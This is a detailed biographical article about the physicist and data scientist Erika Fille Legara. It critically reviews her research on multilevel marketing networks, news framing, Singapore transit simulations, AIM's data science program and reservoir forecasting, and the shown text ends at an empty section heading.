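# Erika Fille Legara: from complex systems physics to data science and public AI research in the Philippines

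## Physics training at the University of the Philippines and the first studies of social systems

Erika Fille Legara is a Filipino physicist and data scientist. She modelled social and urban systems in Manila and Singapore, then founded the master's program in data science at the Asian Institute of Management (AIM), a graduate business school in Makati, Metro Manila. Since 2024 she has led a government research center for artificial intelligence, which began under the trade department and later moved to the Department of Education.

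She studies complex systems, which have many interacting parts and collective behavior that can't be worked out from any one part. In city traffic, the usual example, a jam can form even when every driver is acting sensibly. She repeatedly uses two tools, networks and agent-based models. A network is a set of points and the links between them, such as people and their friendships or words that appear in the same sentence. Researchers study a network's shape because it affects what happens on the network. An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individuals each follow simple rules and the researcher observes the overall pattern that results.

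The case for using physics to study people rests on an analogy with gases. Nobody can follow every molecule in a room, but pressure and temperature still obey laws because individual differences average out over huge numbers of molecules. The approach assumes that crowds and markets have similar regularities. Its weak point is the rules for individual behaviour. Experiments show physicists how molecules collide, but a modeller mostly has to assume how a person decides whether to join a sales scheme, so it is important to check the model against data about actual people.

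### Training at Diliman

Legara studied at the National Institute of Physics, on the Diliman campus of the University of the Philippines (UP). She received her bachelor's degree in 2006, her master's in 2008 and her doctorate in 2011, according to her own website and *Erika Fille Tupas Legara*, a profile from the Philippine Department of Science and Technology (DOST). She graduated cum laude from the bachelor's program, according to *Erika Fille T. Legara, PhD*, her faculty page at the Asian Institute of Management. By then she had been in the physics institute's complexity science group for two years. According to Bookshelf's *Data Science as Nation-Building*, a publisher's profile, she spent five years at UP's Instrumentation Physics Laboratory before she left for Singapore, which would fit 2006 to 2011 if the count starts at her first degree.

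She also taught at the institute as an instructor and, presumably later, as an assistant professor. Her faculty page lists both posts without years. Conference papers list her at the institute as late as October 2011, and she was a postdoctoral researcher in Singapore by February 2013, so she probably taught there sometime between 2006 and 2012.

In 2010 she attended the Complex Systems Summer School of the Santa Fe Institute, an American research center for complexity science. When she finished her doctorate in 2011, UP Diliman's College of Science named her its most outstanding PhD graduate and gave her the Edgardo Gomez award for excellence in dissertation research. The Asian Institute of Management also lists a prize from the physics institute for the most outstanding doctoral student, a science department scholarship, and runner-up places in two poster exhibitions of the National Research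 Council of the Philippines.

Legara's 2011 doctoral dissertation, *Implications of the topological properties of networks in the dynamics in marketing*, covered marketing, competition and the framing of news. Her adviser was Christopher Monterola, who co-wrote most of her early papers. She had also examined competition in a 2009 journal article with two other physicists, which used differential equations to compare two ways of winning customers. Targeting tight local cliques won a larger share of the population than advertising to random individuals everywhere. Multilevel marketing, which she had been studying since she was an undergraduate, rests on more or less the same premise.

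### Who earns in multilevel marketing

Distributors for a multilevel marketing company earn money from the goods they sell and from commissions on the people they recruit, the people those recruits bring in, and so on. Everyone below a member is that member's "downline". A pyramid scheme has the same structure but no product of real value, so the money comes from joining fees. Recruiters often promise that a downline will grow without limit.

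A simple example, which is not Legara's model, shows the problem with this promise. If every member recruits exactly five people, the first level below the founder has 5 members, the second has 25, and level *n* has 5 to the power *n*. Eleven levels bring the total, including the founder, to about 61 million people. The twelfth level needs 244 million more, roughly twice the population of the Philippines. Wherever recruitment stops, about four in five members are on the bottom level and have recruited nobody.

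Recruiting is harder than the arithmetic above implies, because most people's contacts overlap and a new recruit doesn't always bring five fresh ones. Legara (2013) made this point in *Thinking through pyramid-like business schemes*, a newspaper column written after a scam had allegedly taken at least 12 billion pesos from some 15,000 people. She asked readers to imagine five friends who are all friends with one another. Once one member has signed up all five, none of them has anybody left to recruit inside the circle.

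In *Earning potential in multilevel marketing enterprises*, Legara, Monterola and colleagues (2008) worked out how much members could earn under two common compensation plans. A unilevel plan sets no limit on how many people a member may recruit directly. In a binary plan, each member has only two places directly underneath, so later recruits have to go further down the tree. The paper was published in *Physica A* and drew on Legara's undergraduate and master's theses.

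The team built an agent-based model in which agents recruit along their social ties. These ties form a "small-world" network, in which people cluster in cliques but a short chain of acquaintances connects almost any two of them. Legara, Juanico and colleagues (2007) took a more analytical approach in *Growth and robustness of multilevel marketing company*, treating the company as a branching process, a standard model in probability theory in which each member produces a random number of new members. If the average number is *m*, the expected size of the *n*th generation is *m* to the power *n*. The network grows while *m* is above one and dies out when it stays below one. They validated the method on real-world data and found it consistent with the simulations.

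The 2008 study showed that the network's growth slows once it passes a certain size. Earnings in binary plans followed the Pareto "80–20" rule, under which a fifth of the members collect four fifths of the money, and the most recent members did badly. *Preferential attachment model of multilevel marketing*, a paper for a Philippine physics conference, offers a likely reason. It treats binary recruitment as a process in which members who already have many links attract more of the new ones. Unilevel plans showed no such concentration, and Legara and colleagues concluded that a unilevel member's potential earnings did not depend on position in the network, so a late joiner who recruits energetically can overtake an early one.

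Daquis, Castañeda and colleagues (2013), in *Profitability and Growth Topology Analysis of Unilevel-type of Network Marketing Structures*, cite the 2008 paper as finding that the first 20 percent of unilevel members took 30 percent of total income. If income did not depend on position at all, they would have taken 20 percent, so joining early still seems to have helped a little.

The simulation by Daquis and colleagues was much less favorable to the unilevel plan. The earliest fifth of members took between 49 and 80 percent of the income, depending on how hard everyone recruited, and only about 6 percent of distributors made a profit from recruitment commissions alone. This does not refute the finding by Legara's team, because the simulation's assumptions build in much of the advantage of being early. Daquis and colleagues set the maximum probability that an invited person joins at 50 percent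 near the top of the network and lowered it in steps to 5 percent below the thirtieth level. They acknowledge that this makes the skew unsurprising and that they had no real data to calibrate against, whereas Legara's team had some. Still, the disagreement suggests that the finding that position doesn't matter depends heavily on how quickly willing recruits run out.

The abstract of the 2008 paper reports good agreement with data from real multilevel marketing companies in the Philippines, but in her later column Legara says the slowdown also showed up in data from "an actual MLM company", which sounds like one firm. A single company's growth can slow for reasons unrelated to cliques of friends, such as a rival or a bad product. *A Pyramid Scheme Model Based on "Consumption Rebate" Frauds* (2019) offers some later support from elsewhere for the small-world assumption. It compared four kinds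 of network against a real pyramid scheme and found that a small-world network fit, though its conclusion is explicitly speculative.

An earlier student paper, *Robustness of multilevel network marketing plans under influenced quitting* (Legara, Litong-Palima and Saloma, 2005), simulated what happens when members leave and their departure influences the people near them. The unilevel and binary plans both broke down completely at the same threshold of social quitting, 0.787. But when quitting cascaded through the network, the unilevel plan decayed faster, at a rate of 0.55 against 0.45 for the binary. The binary plan, which treated latecomers worse in the 2008 results, therefore held together longer.

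### Whether the paper "proved" such schemes unsustainable

The 2008 paper shows that growth slows, both in a model and in some field data. Bookshelf overstates this when it says Legara "proved" through simulation that the pyramid-type schemes emerging in the Philippines were inherently unsustainable. A company whose growth has slowed has not necessarily collapsed, and a simulation can prove things only about the simulated society.

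Legara made the stronger claim in the 2013 column, where she argued that schemes that depend solely on recruitment to make money are "inevitably bound to collapse" because people run out of friends to sign up. She explicitly distinguished these schemes from legitimate companies with real products, naming Tupperware, Herbalife and Avon.

Legara's co-author Juanico later supplied the best evidence for distinguishing a multi-level marketing company's survival from how well its members do. In *Critical network effect induces business oscillations in multi-level marketing systems* (2012), he collected quarterly membership figures for four publicly listed companies, in one case going back to 1994. Membership rose and fell for more than a decade without dying out. In his model, members recruit along social ties, compete for the same customers, and drop out partly because people like them are dropping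 out. Weaker sellers join in large numbers and leave soon after. A company can therefore last for decades while being a poor deal for many of the people who pass through it, so "unsustainable" doesn't accurately describe the problem.

In theory, even a pure recruitment scheme could keep going indefinitely if it grew more slowly than the supply of new people to recruit, as the notebook page *Multi-Level Marketing* points out. Real schemes may grow far more slowly than the times-five arithmetic suggests. *A Pyramid Scheme Model Based on "Consumption Rebate" Frauds* estimates an average of about 1.28 recruits per participant, assuming the scheme spread as a simple tree. At that rate, it takes 56 generations for a single generation to reach a million people, compared with nine at five recruits each. A scheme with no product can therefore last many generations before it runs out of recruits, but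 the last people to join still lose their money whenever it stops.

The history doesn't really support Bookshelf's claims that the work was also pioneering and that Legara was one of the first to point out the red flags. Daquis and colleagues cite a 1984 probability model in which participants' earnings already depended on when they joined and only a small percentage made money. The small-world idea had also appeared in the physics literature three years before the *Physica A* paper, when Kim, Jun and colleagues (2005) applied it in *Network Marketing on a Small-World Network*. The Philippine securities regulator had issued a public advisory in 2002. Legara's team seems to have added the side-by-side comparison of two compensation plans, together with local data, which is a respectable contribution for work that began as an undergraduate thesis.

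### Opinion columns and news frames

During her doctoral years, Legara also worked on two lines of research on newspaper text. One tested whether a program could tell which columnist wrote a piece. In *Opinion column articles author attribution*, Legara, Monterola and Abundo (2009) measured 104 features of each of 157 *Philippine Daily Inquirer* columns by four columnists. The full version came out in *Physica A* in 2011. Its abstract, which DOST reproduces, describes features such as the frequency of common words, words per sentence and sentences per paragraph.

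The team used linear discriminant analysis, an old statistical method that finds the weighted combination of features that best separates the groups. The columns were short, and with about 39 per author and 104 features, a program can easily fit chance patterns in the sample and then fail on new columns. The team therefore ranked the features and added them one at a time. They ranked by effect size rather than by word frequency, the obvious choice. Effect size is roughly how far apart the authors' averages are compared with the spread in each author's own writing.

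Ranking by effect size gave an average accuracy of 93 percent on columns held back for testing, against 80 percent for ranking by frequency and at most about 31 percent for chance. Some rare words were very good at telling authors apart, and a frequency ranking discards them. The method also did nearly perfectly on the undisputed *Federalist* papers of Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, a standard test case for authorship methods. However, the conference version counts semantic features among the 104, and columnists tend to have favorite subjects, so part of the 93 percent may come from what the four wrote about rather than how they wrote.

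The other line of research dealt with framing, the choice of which aspects of an issue a text makes prominent. Legara and Clarissa David, a communication researcher at UP, studied two decades of newspaper coverage of the dispute over population policy, in which the Catholic Church opposed state support for contraception. In their first attempt, in 2010, they linked words that occurred together in 146 articles from the *Manila Bulletin* and found three clusters: economic development, maternal health and the position of the church.

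The 2013 paper in *Expert Systems with Applications* is about how to identify frames in articles. Traditionally, a human coder reads each article and assigns it to one of several predefined frames, an approach that relies heavily on the coder's judgment. The communication scholars Matthes and Kohring proposed having coders record only small elements of each article, then using a clustering procedure to group those elements into frames. Legara, Monterola and David kept the human coding but turned the elements into a network and used a computer to group them by finding communities in it.

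The choice of clustering procedure matters because it determines how many frames an analysis finds. In *Juxtaposing clustering techniques in framing analysis*, Legara and Monterola (2011) compared latent class analysis, which some framing scholars considered the most advanced option, with a network method that maximizes modularity. The modularity of a proposed division of a network is based on the number of links inside the groups minus the number expected by chance. The method selects the division with the highest modularity, which also determines the number of groups. They found that the network method gave a more precise and reliable count of frames.

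The frame analysis has no accuracy figure comparable to the 93 percent, because there is no set of correct frames to check the results against. The closest substitute is agreement between methods. In a related 2011 comparison on Philippine population news from 1987 to 2007, clustering the coded elements produced three groups that matched the frames human coders had been using.

A companion study automated more of the analysis. In *News Frames of the Population Issue in the Philippines*, David, Legara and colleagues (2014) ran 346 articles from three newspapers through a program that removes function words, merges variants of a term, and counts how often concepts appear together within a 20-word window that slides along the text. These counts are the link weights in a network of 4,061 concepts. The team then kept the ten strongest links for each of six political labels. "Population management"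 was linked to development, "reproductive health" to women and young people, and "pro-life" to the church, abortion and contraception. David and colleagues say that researchers must still interpret the results of this whole family of methods.

The 2010 paper also concluded that Filipinos could not agree on a population policy because the two sides framed the issue differently. Word counts can show this difference but not that it caused the deadlock, and the church's leverage over elected officials was a simpler possible explanation. Congress passed the Reproductive Health Bill at the end of 2012 despite the church's continued opposition, and conservative groups immediately challenged the new law in the Supreme Court.

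## Research at A*STAR in Singapore: trains, commuters and taxis

After her doctorate, Legara moved to Singapore to work for the government's Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR). Her faculty page at the Asian Institute of Management lists four posts at A*STAR. She seems to have started as a research fellow at the Singapore Immunology Network, then risen from Scientist I to Scientist III at the Institute of High Performance Computing.

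The page gives no dates, but *Asia's Rising Scientists* (2022), an interview in the magazine *Asian Scientist*, puts her stay at "almost six years" and her return to the Philippines in 2017. She still listed the University of the Philippines as her affiliation on papers in October 2011, so she probably arrived in late 2011 or early 2012. By May 2013 she was at the computing institute. The dates of her promotions remain unclear, as does the subject of her immunology fellowship, since her list of journal articles includes no immunology paper.

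Most of her work from Singapore is about cities and transport, but she also continued to work on Philippine topics with Clarissa David. One of their papers, which DOST summarizes, used exit polls from the 2010 Senate election, in which each voter could pick 12 candidates. Voters often put media celebrities and members of political dynasties on the same ballot.

Christopher Monterola, her doctoral adviser, worked at the same institute and co-wrote all the main transport papers. Legara is first author of the first rail paper and of the study of passenger types. She is listed second on the paper on the larger rail model, after Nasri Bin Othman, and third of seven on the taxi paper, after Bo Yang and Shen Ren. A*STAR's own article on the rail work, *Helping trains take the strain* (2014), credits "Christopher Monterola and colleagues" and names Legara only in the references, although she is first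 author of one of the two papers it describes.

### A simulated rail network

Rail passengers in Singapore tap a smart card when they enter one station and when they leave another. The records show where and when each journey started and ended, but not which route the passenger took, how crowded the platform was, or how many full trains passed before the passenger could board. The team built agent-based models to simulate what happened between the two taps.

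In *Critical capacity, travel time delays and travel time distribution of rapid mass transit systems* (2014), Legara, Monterola and colleagues simulated commuters, trains and stations, then varied how many people a train could hold. Past a certain load, delays grew exponentially. They also added passengers in three patterns: all at one station, evenly across stations, or in a geometric pattern meant to resemble the effect of land use.

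*Simulating Congestion Dynamics of Train Rapid Transit using Smart Card Data* (Othman, Legara and colleagues, 2014) presents the larger model, which covers the whole network of the time, with 121 stations and seven lines. The model uses a week of anonymized records, about 14 million journeys on 2 million cards. Each journey becomes one simulated commuter, who appears at the origin station at the recorded tap-in time and has to reach the recorded destination. The commuter walks to the platform, waits, boards, changes lines if necessary, and walks out.

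Trains leave every 1.5 to 4.5 minutes at peak hours and every 4.5 to 7.5 minutes otherwise. They stop for about half a minute at ordinary stations and a minute at interchanges. A full-size train holds 1,920 people and a light-rail train 105. Anyone who can't get on waits for the next one, and the model records this as a missed train.

Where two stations were linked by more than one sensible route, the team used journey times to infer how passengers split between the routes. Travel times on a single route follow a lopsided bell curve called a Gumbel distribution. If the times between two stations form two of these curves, passengers are probably using two routes, and the area under each curve gives the share of passengers on that route.

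A small increase in passengers can leave many more people waiting, as a simple calculation (not the team's) shows. If 1,900 people arrive on a platform for each train, and each train comes in empty with 1,920 seats, everyone gets on. If 2,000 arrive instead, an increase of about 5 percent, the number left waiting grows by 80 with each train and reaches 800 after ten trains.

Othman and colleagues put the network's critical point at roughly 10 percent above existing demand. The "population" of 2 million in their results refers to the 2,078,010 journeys made on one Monday, so the 10 percent is growth in journeys, not residents. The threshold isn't sharp. At 10 percent growth, average travel time barely rose while missed trains nearly tripled, from 22,000 to 62,000. All three of their measures began to grow steeply at different points between 2 and 3 million journeys. These runs assumed that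 operators had already lengthened the peak-hour timetable to five hours each morning and evening, so the real network may have had less room for growth than 10 percent. A*STAR's article cites a forecast that Singapore's population would grow by 26 percent by 2030.

The team also tested whether persuading people to travel at quieter times would help. Some commuters who would have entered stations between 7 and 9 in the morning came between 6 and 7 instead, with a similar shift in the evening. The gains were modest. They were largest when 20 percent of peak commuters shifted and smaller at 30 percent, perhaps because those who shifted began to crowd the new hour.

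To check the model, the team withheld the real journey times and compared them with the simulated ones. They used the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap and equals 1 when they are identical. Over the week, it averaged 0.936 for the busiest pairs of stations. Two stricter measures were near 0.8.

The agreement is good, but it is a weaker test than it looks because the route choices came from the same kind of journey-time data that the team used for checking. Matching journey times also doesn't confirm the figures for crowding and missed trains, which the cards don't record. Othman and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are highly sensitive to the train timetable, which they had to estimate from public information, and need more calibration before they can be interpreted. The 10 percent threshold is better read as a warning that the system was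 close to its limit than as a measurement of that limit.

On some long trips from the second-to-last station on a line, real journey times had a second peak that the simulated times lacked. Other researchers had already suggested that this happens because some passengers first ride out to the end of the line to get a seat for the trip into town. The simulation included full trains but not this habit, so the difference suggested that passengers' choices, rather than overcrowding, caused the second peak. In *A data-driven agent-based model of congestion* (2015), the journal version, the team reproduced the effect and estimated how many people the trains could effectively carry. The threshold remained about 10 percent. The CoMSES catalogue of simulation models lists no code for either journal paper, which makes the results hard for outsiders to rerun.

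A related 2016 paper, with Nan Hu as first author, examined how shops and other amenities affect public transport use. Its model predicted that ridership would rise as planners added amenities, start to fall after a 55 percent increase, and drop below existing levels at 110 percent. The team took this as support for Singapore's plan to build regional centers away from downtown. But the model was trained on data from the existing city, and more than doubling the amenities would go far beyond those conditions.

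### Guessing the type of passenger

In *Inferring Passenger Type from Commuter Eigentravel Matrices*, Legara and Monterola (2015) tried to infer from travel patterns alone whether a card belonged to an adult, a child or student, or a senior citizen. Singapore's cards already record the passenger type, so they could use those labels for training and testing. The study was published in the journal *Transportmetrica B* in 2018.

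They took three months of bus and train trips by 30,000 regular commuters, with equal numbers of each type, and turned each person's trips into a grid of 42 rows and 20 columns, with one column for each hour from 4 a.m. to midnight. The first 14 rows show the person's average weekday in each of 14 weeks, the next 14 the Saturdays, and the last 14 the Sundays. The grid records the person's characteristic routine. The method doesn't involve eigenvectors, despite the name "eigentravel".

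Each cell holds the minutes spent traveling in that hour, divided by 60, with train minutes multiplied by ten. In the paper's example, a bus ride from 6:51 to 7:02 a.m. puts 9/60, or 0.15, in the 6 a.m. cell and 2/60 in the next one. Eighteen minutes on a train count as 3. Because of the multiplier, a single number reflects both the length of a trip and the kind of vehicle, but it can be ambiguous, since 0.5 could mean half an hour on a bus or three minutes on a train.

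The 840 cells then go into a classifier. Gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, was the best of those they tried. It was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. A random forest, which averages many independent trees, reached 72 percent, and a neural network reached at most 64 percent.

The classifier distinguished children, adults and seniors mainly by the hours they traveled on weekdays. At 6 a.m. most travelers are students, because school starts at about the same time across the city. At 11 a.m. most students and working adults are indoors, while seniors are still traveling. In a sample of results, the classifier mislabeled about 15 percent of children, 27 percent of adults and 31 percent of seniors. Most of its mistakes confused adults with seniors, some of whom presumably still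 work.

The equal split between types makes the method's labels look more reliable than they would be in practice. With a hypothetical but plausible mix of 80 percent adults and 10 percent for each of the other groups, the same error rates would mean only about three in ten cards labeled "senior" belonged to seniors. Legara and Monterola suggest using the method in cities whose cards don't record passenger type. Those cities would still need some labeled cards to train it, since school and office hours differ from place to place.

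The paper doesn't discuss privacy risks. It says the card numbers are anonymous, calls the method "non-invasive", and recommends the results to advertisers who want to reach particular groups at particular times. Advertisers could use hourly totals for each group, which would reveal little about anyone. But the method works by labeling individual cards, and the results show that an anonymous card can still reveal something personal about its owner. Children were the easiest group to identify. The paper also cites earlier studies that used travel records to find people's homes and workplaces, so a discussion of privacy would have been worthwhile.

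### When a city has enough taxis

Yang, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied a similar question about capacity for taxis in *Phase Transition in Taxi Dynamics and Impact of Ridesharing*. They simulated passengers who book a taxi by phone or app and wait for the nearest one available. *Transportation Science* published the paper in 2020. One of its seven authors worked in the land transport division of Singapore's Ministry of Transport.

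In physics, a phase transition happens when a small change in one quantity makes a whole system behave differently, as when water freezes. Here the quantity is the number of taxis. With too few, requests arrive faster than taxis can serve them and the queue keeps growing. Yang and colleagues call this the oversaturated phase, in which each extra taxi cuts waiting sharply. Once there are enough taxis, the system is undersaturated. An empty taxi is always available somewhere, so adding another only makes the nearest one a little closer.

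The boundary gives what they call the optimal number of taxis, *N*\*. Running the simulation for longer shows whether a fleet is below or above *N*\*. If it is below, average travel time keeps rising because the queue never clears; if it is above, the average settles. The boundary is sharp only when passengers book taxis. When taxis roam at random and passengers hail them from the roadside, the curve is smooth, because however many taxis there are, they rarely reach some street corners.

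Ridesharing lowers the number of taxis a city needs. In the simulation, two parties can share a taxi if the detour delays neither by more than three minutes. Sharing always makes the ride itself longer, but when taxis are scarce it can shorten the whole journey by cutting the wait. If enough people agree to share, a system with slightly too few taxis can cross into the other phase, and waiting times drop suddenly. *Dynamics of Taxi-like Logistics Systems* (2018), a more theoretical study, reports the same drop. When taxis are plentiful, sharing adds travel time and saves passengers very little waiting.

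On Singapore's road map, sharing could even lengthen the wait slightly when taxis were plentiful. Empty taxis collected at the edge of the city, while shared taxis in the center were seldom empty and their routes rarely suited a new passenger. Yang and colleagues say real drivers would probably return to the center, which would hide this effect.

They also used a typical day of real demand in Singapore, with 589,243 trips. The real trips averaged about 550 seconds, compared with 900 for randomly generated ones. Shorter trips should need fewer taxis. At about 6.8 trips a second, roughly 3,750 taxis would be carrying passengers at any moment for the real trips, compared with 6,100 for the random ones. But the simulation needed more taxis for the real demand, because trips bunch together in certain places and at certain hours. The bunching also made it easier to match passengers going the same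 way, so sharing helped more.

No city should set its fleet size by the resulting number, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, passengers never give up waiting, drivers never refuse a booking, and traffic never slows down, however many taxis are on the road. If passengers did give up, the transition would be less sharp. "Optimal" also refers only to passengers' time, so a fleet of that size may not earn its drivers a living.

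### Team prizes and use by planners

Legara shared two team prizes during these years. In May 2013 her team won first prize in the IEEE SCALE Challenge, a contest for solving real-world problems with scalable computing methods, hosted by the CCGrid conference in Delft. The winning entry was "Scalable Complex System Modeling for Sustainable City". The conference's awards page lists 11 people for it, with Legara named third and Monterola tenth.

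The second was a country prize in the 2016 Big Ideas competition for sustainable cities, run by the South Korean government and the United Nations. According to Warta Ekonomi's *Big Ideas Competition for Sustainable Cities Launches in South East Asia*, the contest was open to residents of Southeast Asia and South Korea. Its 11 country prizes, three excellence prizes and grand prize came from a fund of just over US$35,000, so a country prize was a modest award.

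Legara told Asian Scientist that she was proudest of the rail research. It had led to two international awards, presumably these two, but she cared more that policymakers had found it useful. The event summary for a talk by Legara and Monterola (2018), *Modeling and Simulations to Investigate Congestion on Subway Systems*, makes the stronger claim that the models were the basis of government policy proposals. Both accounts come from the researchers or their hosts, and a named policy would be better evidence. The working relationship with government is easier to confirm, since Singapore's Land Transport Authority supplied the card data.

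Othman and colleagues had hoped to combine trains, buses and taxis in one model. The institute later built SUMMIT, a simulator of several kinds of transport, which A*STAR describes in *Smart simulations calm commuter chaos*. Vasundhara Jayaraman, who had shared the 2013 prize with Legara, was on the team. By then Legara and Monterola had left for Manila.

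## The Asian Institute of Management: a data science program, a named chair and awards

In 2016 Jikyeong Kang, the president and dean of AIM, invited Legara to return to Manila and start a graduate program in data science. Padillo, in *The Power of Patterns in Data*, a chapter from a book about Filipino women, describes Legara as excited but intimidated, because she would have to write a curriculum with no template. She consulted a mentor at A*STAR and accepted after a day. Padillo reconstructs much of this as dialogue, so the details are probably approximate. Legara gave a plainer account in *A glimpse into AIM and Ateneo’s data science graduate programs*, telling the reporters Marcelo and Vergara that Kang was already preparing a program in data science or analytics when Legara and Christopher Monterola joined.

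Legara joined AIM in 2017. Monterola became head of its new School of Innovation, Technology and Entrepreneurship, and Legara became academic program director of the school's Master of Science in Data Science (MSDS).

### The master's program

According to Padillo, Legara first asked herself what she would want to learn if she went back to graduate school, then worked out the curriculum with Monterola and people from industry. Biographies from the telecom company PLDT (2019) and from WiMLDS, a network for women in machine learning whose Manila team she joined, both say she "chiefly designed" the program. The shared wording suggests both were based on a biography she supplied.

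AIM launched the degree in November 2017 with ten core data science modules, at least four in business management, two electives and a capstone project on a real-world problem, according to Upgrade Magazine's *AIM launches first data science graduate degree program in the Philippines* (2017). It takes 14 months of full-time study (Padillo gives 15, but AIM has repeatedly given 14). The electives AIM lists range from image processing to complexity science, Legara's field.

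Business courses therefore take up at least a quarter of the taught modules, which is a lot for a short technical degree. Legara explained that companies often have technical experts who can't turn their results into advice managers can use. She told Marcelo and Vergara that the mathematics was "not half-baked", but that a data scientist who can't speak a company's language will struggle to get anything adopted.

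Applicants had to pass a standard graduate admission test or AIM's own exam. New graduates needed calculus, linear algebra and one more quantitative subject, such as programming or econometrics. Others could qualify with two years of technical work or experience with data tools.

Classes began in March 2018 with 42 students. Private employers sponsored nearly half of them, and some came from government financial institutions. Only 19 percent, or eight students, were women, according to BusinessMirror's *Big Data, AI must be learned by future executives*.

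The first class built programs to recognize convenience-store products, predict flight delays and tell sick pigs from healthy ones. The second worked on Baybayin, a pre-Hispanic Philippine script, and on predicting stock movements from commodity prices, among other things. Padillo estimates the potential revenue from the two classes' projects at US$10 million and US$40 million, respectively. These estimates don't show that any company adopted a project or made money from one.

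The data science program's third class had 72 students, according to the Asian Institute of Management's *AIM Welcomes Biggest Batch of Future Data Science Leaders* (2020), and the next had 84, according to the Manila Bulletin's *PH's pioneering data science program welcomes record-breaking number of enrollees* (2021).

AIM has always called the MSDS the country's first graduate degree in data science, and that seems to be true. The nearest rival was Ateneo de Manila University, which announced a joint program with Queen Mary University of London in late 2017 and planned to start with ten scholars. When Marcelo and Vergara compared the two programs, AIM was already teaching its 42 students and Ateneo had yet to begin. De La Salle University launched a similar degree in May 2023, according to its Dr. Andrew L. Tan Data Science Institute.

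Being first to offer a degree under that name is a fairly narrow distinction, though, because Philippine universities already taught graduate statistics and computer science, and Legara had learned to analyze data in a physics department. Kang also told reporters that the program was a first for the region, but by 2020 AIM had softened this to "one of the firsts".

AIM also advertises a top-three place in Far East Asia in the data analytics category of Eduniversal, a ranking of master's programs. The MSDS came third in the 2022 edition, between an MBA elective from Waseda University and an accounting degree from Singapore Management University in fourth, so the ranking is only a weak comparison of data science degrees.

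### The Aboitiz Chair and the ACCeSs laboratory

In May 2019 the Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate, gave AIM 500 million pesos (about US$10 million) through its corporate foundation. *Aboitiz landmark endowment to help AIM raise future-proof leaders* (Mesias, 2019) connects the gift to the company's coming centennial. The money paid for two professorial chairs, interest-free student loans and better facilities, and AIM added the Aboitiz name to the school.

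Valdez reported in *Aboitiz Group endows new AIM institute* that Legara and Monterola each took one of the chairs. In *Marriage of true minds*, Arceo-Dumlao (2019) reported that the school's three degree programs enrolled 167 students in 2019, up from 75 in 2017, before the MSDS existed. In its own account, Aboitiz (2026) credits the endowment with helping hundreds of Filipinos into advanced technology careers.

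Legara was also a senior scientist and deputy managing director at AIM's Analytics, Computing, and Complex Systems laboratory (ACCeSs), under its executive managing director, Monterola. AIM intended the lab for joint research between public bodies and companies, and equipped it with a 1.2-petaflops supercomputer, which can do about 1.2 quadrillion calculations a second. She was a senior scientist there by January 2022, but it isn't clear when she took up either post.

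She still used the title of Aboitiz Chair in September 2023. She has presumably given it up since, because the faculty list in the Asian Institute of Management's *Data Science* now gives the chair only to Monterola and describes Legara as an associate professor on work leave. The list names Kenneth T. Co as program director of the MSDS. AIM put Co in charge of a separate master's in data analytics from July 2025 (Asian Institute of Management, 2025), but it is unclear when Co took over Legara's program.

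### Forecasting the water level at Angat Dam

Metro Manila gets about 90 percent of its drinking water from Angat Dam, in the neighboring province of Bulacan. In 2019 the reservoirs ran low, and residents lined up for water while the utilities cut service in rotation. *Forecasting Reservoir Water Levels Using Deep Neural Networks* (Ibañez, Dajac and colleagues, 2021) compared six ways of predicting Angat's level. Legara, the fourth of six authors, worked on the concept and methodology. One co-author worked for Manila Water, the utility that supplied the data. The science department provided most of the funding.

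The team had daily water levels from January 2001 to April 2021, daily rainfall, the amount of water released for irrigation, and the Oceanic Niño Index, a monthly measure of Pacific sea temperatures that tracks El Niño. They trained the models on data through 2017 and tested them on the rest.

Two of the methods are deliberately crude. The naïve method uses today's level as its forecast, and the seasonal mean uses the average for the same date in earlier years. ARIMA, a standard statistical model, predicts each value from recent values and recent errors. The team removed the yearly cycle before applying it. Gradient boosting had earlier worked best for classifying Singapore's commuters.

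The remaining two are neural networks built from long short-term memory (LSTM) units, one using only past water levels and the other using all the data. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary, with learned gates that control how much of the old summary to keep and how much new information to add. In the Angat model, one LSTM reads the past 365 days and passes its summary to a second, which takes the future dates and produces a water level for each. The team represented each date by the sine and cosine of its position in the year, so that December 31 is next to January 1.

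To test each method, the team made a forecast, moved one day from the test data into the history, and forecast again until the data ran out. The average errors, in meters, were:

| Method | 1 day ahead | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 0.29 | 3.34 | 8.39 | 13.41 |
| Seasonal mean | 8.09 | 8.14 | 8.21 | 8.47 |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 3.38 | 7.93 | 11.43 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.26 | 3.06 | 6.21 | 7.34 |
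| Neural network, water levels only | 0.20 | 2.94 | 5.37 | 7.11 |
| Neural network, all data | 0.24 | 2.89 | 5.10 | 6.65 |

A neural network was the most accurate method at every range. Its largest relative gain was at 90 days, where its error was 38 percent smaller than that of the better of the two crude methods. At one day the reduction was 32 percent, but that was only 9 centimeters, and Ibañez and colleagues say water utilities have little need for one-day forecasts. Managers want a week to a month of warning for short-term measures, and at least six months to plan for the dry season. At 30 days the best network's error was about 45 centimeters smaller than the error from assuming no change. At 180 days its error was 21 percent smaller than that of the seasonal mean, but still averaged 6.65 meters.

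The paper also gives the 180-day error as 3.6 percent. This makes the forecast seem more accurate than it is, because the percentage compares the error with the water's full height above sea level, typically around 185 meters, rather than with the much smaller range in which the water rises and falls.

More data didn't always help. The 180-day error fell to 6.46 meters when the team left out the El Niño index, and at 30 days rainfall alone worked best. But the team tried eight combinations of data on the same test period, so the best one will look good partly by luck.

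The test period is also short. Forecasts made a day apart overlap almost completely, so the roughly one thousand 180-day forecasts cover fewer than seven separate half-years, which include the 2019 shortage. A few more years of data could change the 21 percent figure considerably. Forecasting is also difficult because dam operators decide how much water to release, and Ibañez and colleagues say an ideal method would account for those future decisions.

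In a later summary for AIM's alumni office, Ibañez and colleagues say Manila Water's leadership now uses the results for planning and intervention. If so, this is better evidence of practical use than the revenue estimates for the student projects, though the claim comes from the researchers rather than the company. Tejada, Talento and colleagues used an older method for the same dam in *Forecasting of Monthly Closing Water Level of Angat Dam in the Philippines*, fitting a seasonal ARIMA model to monthly levels from 1990 to 2021.

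### Predicting where people move

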